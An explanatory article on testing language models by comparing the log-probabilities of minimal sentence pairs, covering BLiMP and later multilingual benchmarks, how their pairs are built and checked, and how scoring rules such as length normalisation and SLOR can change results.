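# Testing language models by comparing the likelihood of paired texts, and why such benchmarks saturate

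## What does it mean to test a language model by comparing likelihoods?

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and through those probabilities to whole texts. One common way of testing these models, called likelihood comparison, uses the probabilities directly. Researchers take two nearly identical texts, one natural and one altered to be ungrammatical, false or absurd, and compute how probable the model makes each. The model passes if it assigns the natural text the higher probability. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items used to compare models, may contain tens of thousands of these pairs. The best models now score close to 100% on some of these benchmarks, while on others their scores have clustered well below that.

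### From tokens to the probability of a sentence

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce prediction with an unfinished sentence: "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". Most readers would expect "blue", "green" or "clear", but not "refrigerator". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and these probabilities add up to 1.

The candidates are tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. Many tokens are whole words and others are parts of words; *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the examples "un", "der" and "stand". During training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. At this stage nobody marks sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

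The step from single tokens to a whole sentence is the chain rule of probability. The probability of "The cats" is the probability of starting with "The", multiplied by the probability of "cats" given that "The" came before. Each further token adds one more factor. The product shrinks very fast, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition:

log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + ...

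The upright bar means "given". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the same sum with a special start symbol in front, so that the first word also has something to follow. The sum is the log-probability of the text. It is negative because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the more probable of two texts has the sum closer to zero.

### One pair by hand

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a large benchmark of English grammar, opens with the pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The table works through this example using natural logarithms and probabilities invented for illustration.

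| Token | Probability in "The cats annoy Tim." | Logarithm | Probability in "The cats annoys Tim." | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| cats | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.0002 | −8.52 | 0.00001 | −11.51 |
| Tim | 0.002 | −6.21 | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| . | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Whole sentence | 1 in 100 billion | −25.33 | 1 in 5 trillion | −29.24 |

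Subtracting the second total from the first gives 3.91. The result is positive, so this imaginary model passes. In plain probabilities, the grammatical sentence is 50 times as likely as the other.

The first two rows did not affect that result. A model that reads from left to right computes the probability of "cats" from "The" alone, before any verb appears, so that probability is the same in both sentences and cancels in the subtraction. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) therefore compares only the log-probabilities of "is good." and "are good." after "The teacher", which gives the same result as comparing the full sentences.

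Everything from the changed word onward affects the comparison, including words that are identical in the two sentences. In the table, the verb makes the grammatical sentence 20 times as likely, "Tim" doubles that ratio, and the full stop multiplies it by another 1.25. The text after the changed word can sometimes determine the result by itself. As Warstadt and colleagues point out, "are numerous" is much more likely than "is numerous", so a model could rank "The cats are numerous" above "The cats is numerous" even if it gave "is" the higher probability directly after "The cats".

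A real model's vocabulary may split "annoys" into "annoy" and "s". The two sentences then first differ one token later than the table shows, and the altered sentence is one token longer. Each extra token adds another negative number to the sum, so some benchmarks apply length normalisation, dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, words or bytes.

### Pairs, margins and scores

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one controlled respect, one acceptable or true and the other not. The test compares two texts because no probability cutoff can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) explains that there are infinitely many grammatical sentences. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so most of them must fall below any cutoff above zero.

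A sentence's probability also depends on its meaning. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. A minimal pair is meant to hold such influences constant. Hu and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which the bad sentence must differ from the good one by a single error and a reader must still be able to interpret it as an attempt at the same message.

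The difference between the two log-probabilities, 3.91 in the worked pair, is called the margin. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, interpret its sign as the direction of the model's preference and its size as the strength. Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, so a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 10. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, note that during training the probability of the right answer can rise steadily without changing accuracy until it exceeds the probabilities of the alternatives.

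Random guessing scores 50% on average with two candidate texts and 25% with four. A model can score below chance if something irrelevant consistently leads it to assign a higher likelihood to the wrong text.

The maximum score is 100%, but the highest meaningful score is lower if some pairs are mislabeled. In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg made ungrammatical sentences by switching verbs between singular and plural. Sometimes the switched sentence was still good English, since some dialects allow a plural verb after a collective noun such as "group". If 4 pairs in 100 were mislabeled in this way, a flawless judge of English would score 96%. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and a model that scored 99% would have to agree with some of the wrong labels.

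### Why the test needs no training, no prompt and no generated text

A language model already computes log-probabilities at every step, so the tester only has to feed in the sentence and read them off.

One older alternative is to train an additional classifier on sentences that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. Warstadt and colleagues argue that nobody can then distinguish what the language model had already learned from what the classifier learned from the labels. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem because it involves no training on labelled examples.

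The other alternative is to ask the model directly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) contrasts the two approaches using the opening "The keys to the cabinet". A tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or write a prompt that quotes the opening and asks which word is most likely to come next. The prompt also tests whether the model can handle a question about language. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". It could have learned the same sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer "Is this sentence grammatical?".

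How much this matters depends on the model. For the six models that Hu and Levy tested, reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on 21 newer models. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better when tested by comparing probabilities, and larger ones did better when prompted. So Hu and Levy's result doesn't show that prompting generally understates what a model has learned. The two methods also often disagreed about individual pairs, even where both gave high accuracy, which suggests that they measure partly different things.

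Since the model writes nothing, there is no free-form answer to interpret and no randomness from sampling. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities, which most commercial models do not expose.

Many multiple-choice tests look similar but work differently. In the lettered format, the input lists all the options as A, B, C and D, and the model's answer is whichever letter has the highest probability after "Answer:", so the test compares the probabilities of letters rather than of the options' text. In the cloze format, the tester attaches each option to the question separately and scores the option's full text, so the model never sees one option while processing another. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options therefore cannot affect a cloze score. Order can affect a choice between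 labelled options, so Song and colleagues presented their two-sentence questions in both orders and averaged the results.

Cloze scoring is likelihood comparison with a question in front. Lettered scoring is a different test that requires a model to link an answer to its label, which small models often do badly. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) objects that cloze scoring mixes up how good an option is as an answer with how likely its wording is as English. A minimal pair keeps this problem small because its two wordings are almost the same.

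### Where the test came from

Linguists have long relied on acceptability judgments, in which a speaker says whether a sentence sounds right. Asking the speaker to choose between two versions is an idea from the study of perception. Gustav Fechner developed the method, now called two-alternative forced choice, in the nineteenth century. Someone asked whether a very dim light is on may truthfully answer "no" every time. But if the same person has to say whether the light was in the top or bottom half of a screen, and is right well over half the time, they are detecting some of the light. The forced choice keeps their general reluctance to say "yes" from affecting the result. Minimal pairs help in a similar way with language models, which assign tiny probabilities to all whole sentences.

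Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) brought this method to language models in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They tested an LSTM, a kind of neural network that reads a text word by word and carries a memory forward, which was then the leading design for language models. Using sentences from Wikipedia, they checked whether the network gave the verb form the writer had used (such as "write") a higher probability than the other form ("writes"). The most informative cases are those like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where a singular noun, called the attractor, stands between a plural subject and its verb.

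Overall, the language model chose wrongly in 6.78% of cases, while a network trained specifically to predict singular or plural erred in only 0.83%. Most sentences in the sample were easy, so the 6.78% understates the language model's difficulty with this kind of grammar. A specially trained network that received only the common nouns before the verb erred in just 4.2% of cases. On the hardest sentences, those with several attractors, the language model did worse than chance. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone did not teach a network this kind of grammar.

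By 2018, Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had overturned that conclusion by showing that LSTMs trained only to predict the next word could reach high accuracy on agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) reviews their work.

Marvin and Linzen then gave the test its present form. They were dissatisfied with perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts unseen text, because difficult constructions are too rare in ordinary text to affect it much. In one comparison they cite, the model with slightly better perplexity made three times as many agreement errors on hard sentences. So they built about 350,000 sentence pairs. They compared the probabilities of complete sentences, whereas earlier studies had compared a single verb.

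Comparing the likelihood of whole sentences makes it possible to test grammar that can't be tested by comparing single words. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "Most students have ever lived here" is not, but the error only becomes clear at "ever", several words after the sentences diverge. However, a whole-sentence comparison is also affected by how common the differing words are. Marvin and Linzen found that people chose the correct version 98% of the time, while the LSTM did so 40% of the time. A much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four, managed 6%, apparently because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". Word-by-word figures suggested that the LSTM did find "ever" more likely after "No" than after "Most", but not by enough to offset the advantage the wrong sentence had gained from starting with "Most".

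The LSTM's accuracy on subject-verb agreement ranged from 94% on simple sentences such as "The author laughs" to 50%, which is chance, on the main verb of sentences such as "The farmer that the parents love swims", where people scored 85%. The LSTM did better than people on the verb inside the relative clause ("love" in the same example), scoring 84% to their 78%.

Later researchers often treat the 2018 paper as the origin of the method, although Marvin and Linzen say their criterion follows earlier work, including the 2016 study. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) describes minimal pairs as the most common way to evaluate the syntax of language models today.

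## How are the pairs made and checked?

A grammar benchmark needs thousands of ungrammatical sentences that each contain exactly one error. Ordinary text contains few such sentences, so researchers make their own. For BLiMP, Warstadt and colleagues wrote scripts that generated 67,000 pairs. Researchers have built many later benchmarks with other methods, partly to avoid the weaknesses of script-generated pairs.

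BLiMP has 67 paradigms in 12 areas of grammar. Each paradigm has 1,000 pairs that test the same contrast. In the table, a slash separates the acceptable version from the altered one. The last two columns give the accuracy of GPT-2 (the best model Warstadt and colleagues tested) and of individual people.

| Area | Paradigms | Example | GPT-2 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | 89.0 | 90.9 |
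| Determiner-noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs. | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Reflexive agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves / herself. | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle. | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark. | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself. | 80.1 | 87.3 |
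| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping. | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Ellipsis | 2 | Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few. / Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 86.6 | 85.0 |
| Filler-gap | 7 | Brett knew what / that many waiters find. | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Islands | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6 | 84.9 |
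| Negative polarity items | 7 | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over. | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. | 71.3 | 86.6 |

"Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that normally needs a negation or something similar in the sentence. In the binding example, "himself" must refer to someone in its own clause, and the only candidate is Lori, which BLiMP treats as a woman's name. An island is a part of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. In the island example, "which" and "bikes" form one phrase, so "which" can't move to the front alone.

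### Templates and an annotated vocabulary

For each paradigm, linguists wrote a template that fixes the order of the phrases in both sentences. A script fills the template from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. Each item is labeled for grammar and meaning, such as whether a noun is plural and what kinds of object a verb takes. To make a pair with "ever", for example, the script picks a subject and a verb, and adds an object if the verb needs one. It uses the same subject and verb phrase in both sentences, so only the adverb differs.

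This method can produce any number of ungrammatical sentences and holds everything except the contrast constant. It also allows wide coverage. Warstadt and colleagues compared their list of contrasts with syntax textbooks and included most of the recurring topics that a template can express. Their vocabulary is much larger than that of Marvin and Linzen, who used fewer than 200 words.

The sentences can be odd, however, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues answer that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so any difference in probability still comes from the grammar. But Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) found in *MultiBLiMP 1.0* that models had smaller margins on sentences whose wording they predicted poorly, and were more likely to get those pairs wrong. Oddness may therefore lower a model's score even when it affects both sentences.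 A mistake in one template or vocabulary label can also spoil hundreds of pairs.

### Why the two sentences have equal length

Warstadt and colleagues included only contrasts that they could express as two sentences of equal length, differing in at most one vocabulary item. Otherwise the shorter sentence would have an advantage. In the invented pair "She put the keys on the table" and "She put the keys", the second sentence is ungrammatical but three words shorter, so a model would probably give it the higher probability. A model could fail this pair even if it had learned that "put" requires a location.

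Contrasts that depend on leaving words out are therefore hard to include. BLiMP tests missing objects by changing the verb, as in "The Lutherans couldn't skate around" and "The Lutherans couldn't disagree with". This keeps the sentences the same length, but one verb may be more common than the other. The equal-length requirement is also why ellipsis, the omission of words that the listener can supply, has only two paradigms. In the table's example, the two sentences differ only in the position of "important".

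BLiMP also does not test two of the three standard principles that govern pronouns and names, because plain text can't show who a pronoun refers to. For example, "Lori helped her" is ungrammatical only if "her" means Lori. The benchmark excludes invented forms such as "breaked" because some models of the time had a fixed list of whole words and could not process others.

The rule doesn't guarantee that both sentences have the same number of tokens. Warstadt and colleagues counted vocabulary items, so "visit" and "drop by" each count as one. They say that such differences in word count are mostly random and don't systematically favour either sentence. Two forms of the same verb can also differ in token count, and Jumelet and colleagues found that models did worse when the correct form had more tokens.

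The Dutch benchmark *BLiMP-NL* (Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the words at the point where the error appears to be the same in both sentences. In "Ik bekijk de foto van mezelf" ("I look at the photo of myself") and "Wij bekijken de foto van mezelf" ("We look at the photo of myself"), the error appears at "mezelf". Because both sentences contain that word, its overall frequency cannot favour either. The part before it may differ in length by one word. This control also reduced coverage. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues began with a list of over 200 Dutch paradigms and kept 84.

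### Checking BLiMP's labels with people

The scripts label the sentences automatically, so Warstadt and colleagues checked whether English speakers agreed with the labels. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and accepted only those in the United States who said they were native speakers. They tested five pairs from each paradigm, and twenty people chose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. This gave 6,700 judgments on 335 pairs, which make up 0.5% of the benchmark.

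The majority chose the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs, while individual judgments matched the label 88.6% of the time. Individuals may misread a sentence or click carelessly, but these mistakes tend to cancel out when 20 people vote. A model that scored 90% would do better than the average individual in this study but would still make mistakes that a majority vote would avoid. A model that always agreed with the majority would score about 96%, though this estimate could be off by about two percentage points in either direction because the sample was small.

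A paradigm needed majority agreement on at least four of its five pairs to stay in the benchmark, and two paradigms failed. Five pairs can catch a badly broken template but will often miss a moderately faulty one. If 20% of a paradigm's labels were wrong, a random sample of five would still pass about 74% of the time.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) reanalysed the released judgments, which cover 348 pairs. For 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half the raters chose the intended sentence. Raters split evenly, for example, on "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". The released file lists 70 paradigms, but the final benchmark has 67, so some of the 19 pairs may come from paradigms that are not in the benchmark.

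Tang and Qu point out that disagreement doesn't prove a label is wrong, because speakers of different dialects may judge a sentence differently. BLiMP follows mainstream American English, so it would count "Suzy don't lie" as an error, although some speakers accept it. It also relies on stereotyped links between names and gender, and marks "Mary hugged himself" as ungrammatical.

### The first results

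Warstadt and colleagues tested four models. A 5-gram model, which uses only the previous four words, scored 61.2%, so patterns among neighbouring words are enough to solve some pairs but not most. An LSTM scored 69.8%, Transformer-XL, an early model with the transformer design that chatbots now use, scored 69.6%, and GPT-2 scored 81.5%. These are corrected figures, since Warstadt and colleagues announced in August 2021 that the journal version had misreported some results.

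GPT-2 did about as well as people on agreement but was 14 points behind them on islands, where the LSTM and Transformer-XL scored slightly below chance. Warstadt and colleagues thought the amount of training text mattered most. The LSTM and Transformer-XL had each learned from about 100 million tokens, and GPT-2 from an estimated 8 billion. Four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, scored nearly the same.

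They also trained the LSTM and Transformer-XL on different amounts of text and estimated from the trend that the two models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on islands and negative polarity items. The estimate did not apply well to other models. GPT-2, trained on only about 8 billion tokens, had already closed more than 60% of the LSTM's gap to human accuracy in both areas.

### Three alternatives to templates

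Jumelet and colleagues made pairs by automatically changing real sentences in many languages. Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) wrote the Romanian pairs in *BLiMP-RO* by hand. Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) collected the pairs in *QFrBLiMP* from an official guide to French usage in Quebec.

| Benchmark | Pairs | What it covers | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 67,000 | 67 contrasts in English | 20 people for each of 335 pairs |
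| MultiBLiMP | 128,321 | Subject-verb agreement in 101 languages | Spot checks |
| BLiMP-RO | 493 written by hand, 5,942 generated | 50 phenomena in Romanian | 50 to 56 people for each handwritten pair, two or three for each generated one |
| QFrBLiMP | 1,761 | 20 phenomena in Quebec French | 12 people for every pair |

### Changing real sentences automatically

MultiBLiMP relies on two public resources. Universal Dependencies is a collection of treebanks, which are sets of sentences annotated with the grammatical role of each word. UniMorph lists word forms with their features, such as "plural" or "past tense". Jumelet and colleagues built the pairs in four steps:

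1. A program searches the treebanks for sentences in which a noun is the subject of a verb. It skips sentences marked as malformed, and subjects that contain a conjunction such as "and".
2. It tests whether the language requires agreement, by counting how often a plural subject has a plural verb, for example. In Dutch the figure is about 99% for subjects that come before the verb.
3. It replaces the verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender, turning "The boy walks" into "The boy walk".
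4. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each combination of conditions in a language, such as a singular subject before its verb, and favours rarer kinds of sentence. This reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321.

The second step prevents a serious labelling error. In Turkish, a plural subject can have either a singular or a plural verb, so "Oğlanlar yürüyor" ("The boys are walking", with a singular verb) is correct. Only 16% of plural subjects that came before their verb had a plural verb. Changing verbs from plural to singular without this step would label good Turkish as ungrammatical and penalise models for assigning a higher probability to the more common form. The program discards a condition if the counts show that agreement is not required. If there are too few examples to decide, it keeps the condition and marks it as uncertain. For 14 of the 101 languages, the test could not confirm agreement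 under any condition.

This approach can cover languages for which nobody has written templates, and the acceptable sentences come from real texts, but the range of grammar is narrow. MultiBLiMP tests only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, which is more common in Indo-European languages than elsewhere. Mistakes in the treebanks also carry over into the pairs. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues warn that a public treebank may be part of a model's training text. A model trained on the original sentence could assign it a higher likelihood for that reason.

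Jumelet and colleagues did not ask native speakers to validate the whole set, so the share of bad labels is unknown. *BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark of polarity items that also alters treebank sentences, gives some idea of the risk. Its auditors checked pairs in 17 languages, and in 61 of 638 judgments (9.6%) they found that the pair lacked the intended contrast. Most of the problems arose because the source sentence was already odd or contained an idiom. The auditors deliberately included many pairs on which models had been most strongly right or wrong, so the rate for the whole benchmark could differ.

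Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models. The best two, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%. Llama 3 scored 99.0% in English but averaged 81.1% in the languages rarest on the web. Larger models did better, which was not true of the four sizes of GPT-2 on BLiMP. Post-training, the later stage that turns a model into a chat assistant, lowered accuracy by about three points.

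The Goldfish models, small models each trained on a single language, were available for 70 of the languages and did significantly better than every other model in 14 of them. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that a large model can be worse at the grammar of a language that makes up only a tiny part of its training text.

### Writing pairs by hand

Popa and colleagues wrote about ten pairs for each of 50 Romanian phenomena. This let them test features that English lacks, such as the second negative that Romanian requires in "Nimeni nu a venit" ("Nobody came", literally "nobody not has come"). They also included 20 pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one sounds much more natural.

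Native speakers chose the intended sentence in 96% of judgments on the pairs with a grammatical error, compared with 88.6% for BLiMP. The majority agreed with the label on 487 of 488 such items. Careful writing probably explains part of the difference, but the participants were mostly students on language or linguistics courses, and half of the sentences had six words or fewer, so the comparison is imperfect. Popa and colleagues had also removed 20 of the original 528 items, which linguists had written by hand. Some of the removed items had flaws, such as a second agreement error, and others had no consistent answer.

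The wider coverage made the test harder for models. EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, scored 96% on MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs but 82% on the handwritten ones. RoGPT2, a small model trained on Romanian, scored 95% and 90%. It scored 53%, close to chance, on pairs where the wrong sentence is a question that moves a phrase out of an adverbial clause. People scored 99% on those pairs, and a benchmark limited to agreement would have missed the model's weakness.

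Ten pairs per phenomenon give only a rough score, and writing thousands more by hand would be slow. Popa and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 generate 6,000 further pairs from examples, and kept the 5,942 on which all the annotators agreed. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues had already combined 10 handwritten Dutch pairs per paradigm with 90 that GPT-3.5 generated and people checked. In *TatBLiMP* (2026), a benchmark for Tatar, about 42% of the grammatical sentences are newly written, 32% are adapted from a Turkish benchmark, and 26% come from Tatar prose and poetry.

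Human checking is still the expensive part. Language models can check pairs more cheaply, but Tang and Qu found that filtering pairs with them makes a benchmark easier for other language models.

Asking people to choose between two sentences also hides how strong the contrast is. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues instead had people rate single sentences on a seven-point scale, and nobody saw both sentences of a pair. For each of the 22 phenomena, people rated the grammatical sentences higher on average. The difference was very small for one phenomenon, parasitic gaps, in which one question word stands for the missing object of two verbs, as in "Which books did Joris put away without inspecting?".

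### Taking pairs from a guide to correct usage

Quebec's government office for the French language publishes a free online guide that shows correct examples in green and incorrect ones in red. Beauchemin and colleagues went through its 2,667 articles, collected 25,153 labelled sentences and organised them into pairs by hand. Language experts had already written and explained the examples, which cover points that matter in Quebec. The size of the benchmark depends on how many examples the guide contains.

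The main risk is that the labels follow the standard the guide recommends, while many people speak differently. One pair contrasts "je ne pouvais pas" ("I couldn't") with "je pouvais pas", which drops "ne". Another treats the English loanword "addict" as an error and "toxicomane" as correct. A model that prefers the "wrong" version may have learned how people write. Beauchemin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that models may have seen the guide's sentences during training.

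Twelve native speakers judged every pair, and on average 86% of them agreed with the majority. Agreement ranged from 96% for verb endings that sound alike, such as "mangé" and "manger", to 70% for "orphan" prepositions, which have no object after them. The labels for orphan prepositions are confusing because, according to the written description, a preposition needs an object, but in the published example the version with an object is labelled as the error.

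Tang and Qu found further problems in the released data. It contains 1,711 pairs, 50 fewer than the published number, and in 18 of them the two sentences are identical. The fields for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are also swapped throughout, which would reverse the results of anyone who didn't notice. After correcting the swap, they found that half or fewer of the judges had chosen the intended sentence in 112 of the remaining 1,693 pairs (6.6%). The judges split evenly on one such pair, in which the subject is "la majorité des amis de Pierre" ("most of Pierre's friends") and the sentences differ only in whether the verb is singular or plural.

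QFrBLiMP also doesn't require the two sentences in a pair to be the same length, so it can include contrasts such as the missing "ne". The incorrect sentence in that pair is one word shorter, but Beauchemin and colleagues normalised the scores for length.

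## How is a pair scored, and can the scoring rule change the verdict?

Beauchemin and colleagues normalised for length, whereas Warstadt and colleagues compared totals without this adjustment on BLiMP. The two methods can give opposite results for the same model and pair, but only when the texts differ in length or in how common their words are. If both texts have six tokens, dividing each total by six can't change which is higher.

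### One item under seven rules

An invented test item begins "The soup was too salty, so Anna". The wrong ending, A, is "added a little salt", and the right ending, B, is "diluted it with unsalted broth". Suppose the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits "unsalted" in two, so A has 4 tokens and B has 6. The model gives A a total log-probability of −12 and B −15. The other log-probabilities behind the table are also invented.

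| Rule | Formula | Ending A | Ending B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | log P(ending given context) | −12 | −15 | A |
| Mean per token | total ÷ tokens | −12 ÷ 4 = −3.0 | −15 ÷ 6 = −2.5 | B |
| Mean per word | total ÷ words | −12 ÷ 4 = −3.0 | −15 ÷ 5 = −3.0 | Tie |
| Mean per byte | total ÷ bytes | −12 ÷ 19 = −0.63 | −15 ÷ 30 = −0.50 | B |
| PenLP | total ÷ ((5 + tokens) ÷ 6)^0.8 | −8.7 | −9.2 | A |
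| SLOR | (total − unigram total) ÷ tokens | (−12 + 30) ÷ 4 = 4.5 | (−15 + 57) ÷ 6 = 7.0 | B |
| Pointwise mutual information | total − log P(ending given neutral context) | −12 + 18 = 6 | −15 + 27 = 12 | B |

Total log-probability is the simplest score, but it favours short texts. Without a full stop, "She put the keys" can never score lower than "She put the keys on the table", because every text that starts with the longer version also starts with the shorter one. Adding a full stop or an end-of-text marker to both helps, because the model can then give a low probability to stopping after "keys".

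The mean per token removes this advantage but can favour the text with more tokens. In the pair from the first section, "The cats annoy Tim" had a total of −25.33 and "The cats annoys Tim" had −29.24, each over five tokens. If the tokeniser split "annoys" in two and the total stayed the same, the means would be −5.07 for the grammatical sentence and −4.87 for the ungrammatical one, so the model would fail a pair that it passes on the totals.

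Dividing by the number of words or bytes makes the divisor independent of the tokeniser, which helps when comparing models that split text differently. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an English letter takes one while a Cyrillic letter usually takes two. Counting bytes also works for languages that don't put spaces between words, but it still gives longer words a larger divisor, and switching to bytes changes the results on TatBLiMP. PenLP is a compromise whose divisor grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

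SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, also corrects for word frequency. It subtracts the unigram log-probability, which is the score the text would get if each token's probability depended only on how common the token is. The calculation needs token counts from the model's training text, which many developers do not release. Popa and colleagues estimated the counts for existing Romanian models from Wikipedia and a sample of web text.

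Researchers can also apply SLOR to part of a sentence. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) scores a phrase given the words before it, and counts an item as correct only if the well-formed phrase outscores four corrupted versions. The paper gives the chance level as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four involve the same well-formed phrase, so a model that scored the five phrases at random would pass 20% of the time.

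Pointwise mutual information measures how much the context raises the log-probability of an ending. Testers use it mainly for answer options, whose wordings can differ a lot. In 2021, Ari Holtzman and colleagues described a problem they called surface form competition: different wordings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "laptop", split the probability, so each gets less. Subtracting the ending's log-probability after a neutral context, such as "Answer:", gives each wording its own baseline. Unlike SLOR, this needs no training data, because the baseline comes from the model itself. But the result depends on the tester's choice of neutral context. The rule also can't be applied to isolated sentences, which have no context to compare with the neutral one.

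### Models that fill in masked words

Adding up token log-probabilities works for models that read from left to right. BERT is a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) explains that the probability of a sentence does not break down into these masked-token probabilities.

Testers therefore use a substitute called pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) helped to popularise. They hide one token at a time, record the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and add up the results:

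PLL(text) = log P(token 1 | all other tokens) + log P(token 2 | all other tokens) + ...

This sum can be much too high because tokens help predict each other. In "Hong Kong", each word makes the other almost certain, so both log-probabilities are close to zero, even in a sentence where the name is very surprising.

The same thing happens inside a word that the tokeniser splits, as Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*. BERT's tokeniser divides "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". If the tester hides only "so", the other two pieces make it easy to predict. If each piece gets a probability of 0.9 in this way, the whole word scores about −0.3, as if the word itself were highly predictable.

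Kauf and Ivanova's correction hides the target piece and all later pieces of the same word, but leaves the following words visible. For "souvenir", BERT first predicts "so" with the whole word hidden, then "uven" after seeing "so", and then "ir" after seeing both. With invented probabilities of 0.0001, 0.5 and 0.9, the word now scores −10.

On 782 pairs of simple sentences in which BERT's tokeniser split about a fifth of the words, the original method tended to give higher scores to sentences with more tokens, the reverse of what happens with real probabilities. The correction restored the expected pattern and brought BERT's scores closer to GPT-2's. It made less difference on BLiMP, where the two sentences in a pair are very similar. Accuracy there rose from 85.4% to 86.7% for the smaller version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and from 84.2% to 84.7% for the smaller BERT. Hiding the entire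 word while predicting each piece lowered the larger BERT's accuracy from 84.8% to 82.6%, apparently because this penalised split words too heavily.

These scores can also be affected by temperature, a number that divides the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. Raising it makes the probabilities more equal. *More Room for Language* (Samuel, Charpentier and Wold, 2024) notes that BLiMP results depend greatly on temperature and recommends searching for the best value for each model. It reports 85.6% for the smaller BERT, 1.4 points above Kauf and Ivanova's figure for the original method, although other details may have contributed to the difference. If the search uses the benchmark's own labels, the model can't be fairly compared with one tested at the default temperature.

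### How much the rule changes real scores

Popa and colleagues scored their 508 handwritten Romanian items under four rules. RoGPT2 and the small GPT-2 process text from left to right, RoBERT is a masked model, and GPT-BERT can work either way. The small GPT-2 and GPT-BERT were trained on about 10 million words of captions for children's videos.

| Model | Total (%) | Per token (%) | Per word (%) | SLOR (%) |
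|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoGPT2 | 93.9 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| RoBERT | 92.5 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| Small GPT-2 | 63.2 | 73.4 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| GPT-BERT, left to right | 67.3 | 76.9 | 65.8 | 77.5 |
| GPT-BERT, masked | 79.1 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 79.4 |

Dividing by the number of tokens lowered RoGPT2's score by almost 7 points and raised the small GPT-2's by about 10. People scored 96%, so RoGPT2 trailed them by 2 points without the division and 9 with it. GPT-BERT appears to do far better as a masked model when scored by totals, but that advantage shrinks from 12 points to 2 under SLOR.

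RoGPT2 ranks above RoBERT by total and below it by SLOR. This is weaker evidence that the scoring rule matters, because both gaps are under 2 points and could easily reverse with a different set of 508 items. RoBERT's SLOR score also uses Kauf and Ivanova's correction, while its total does not.

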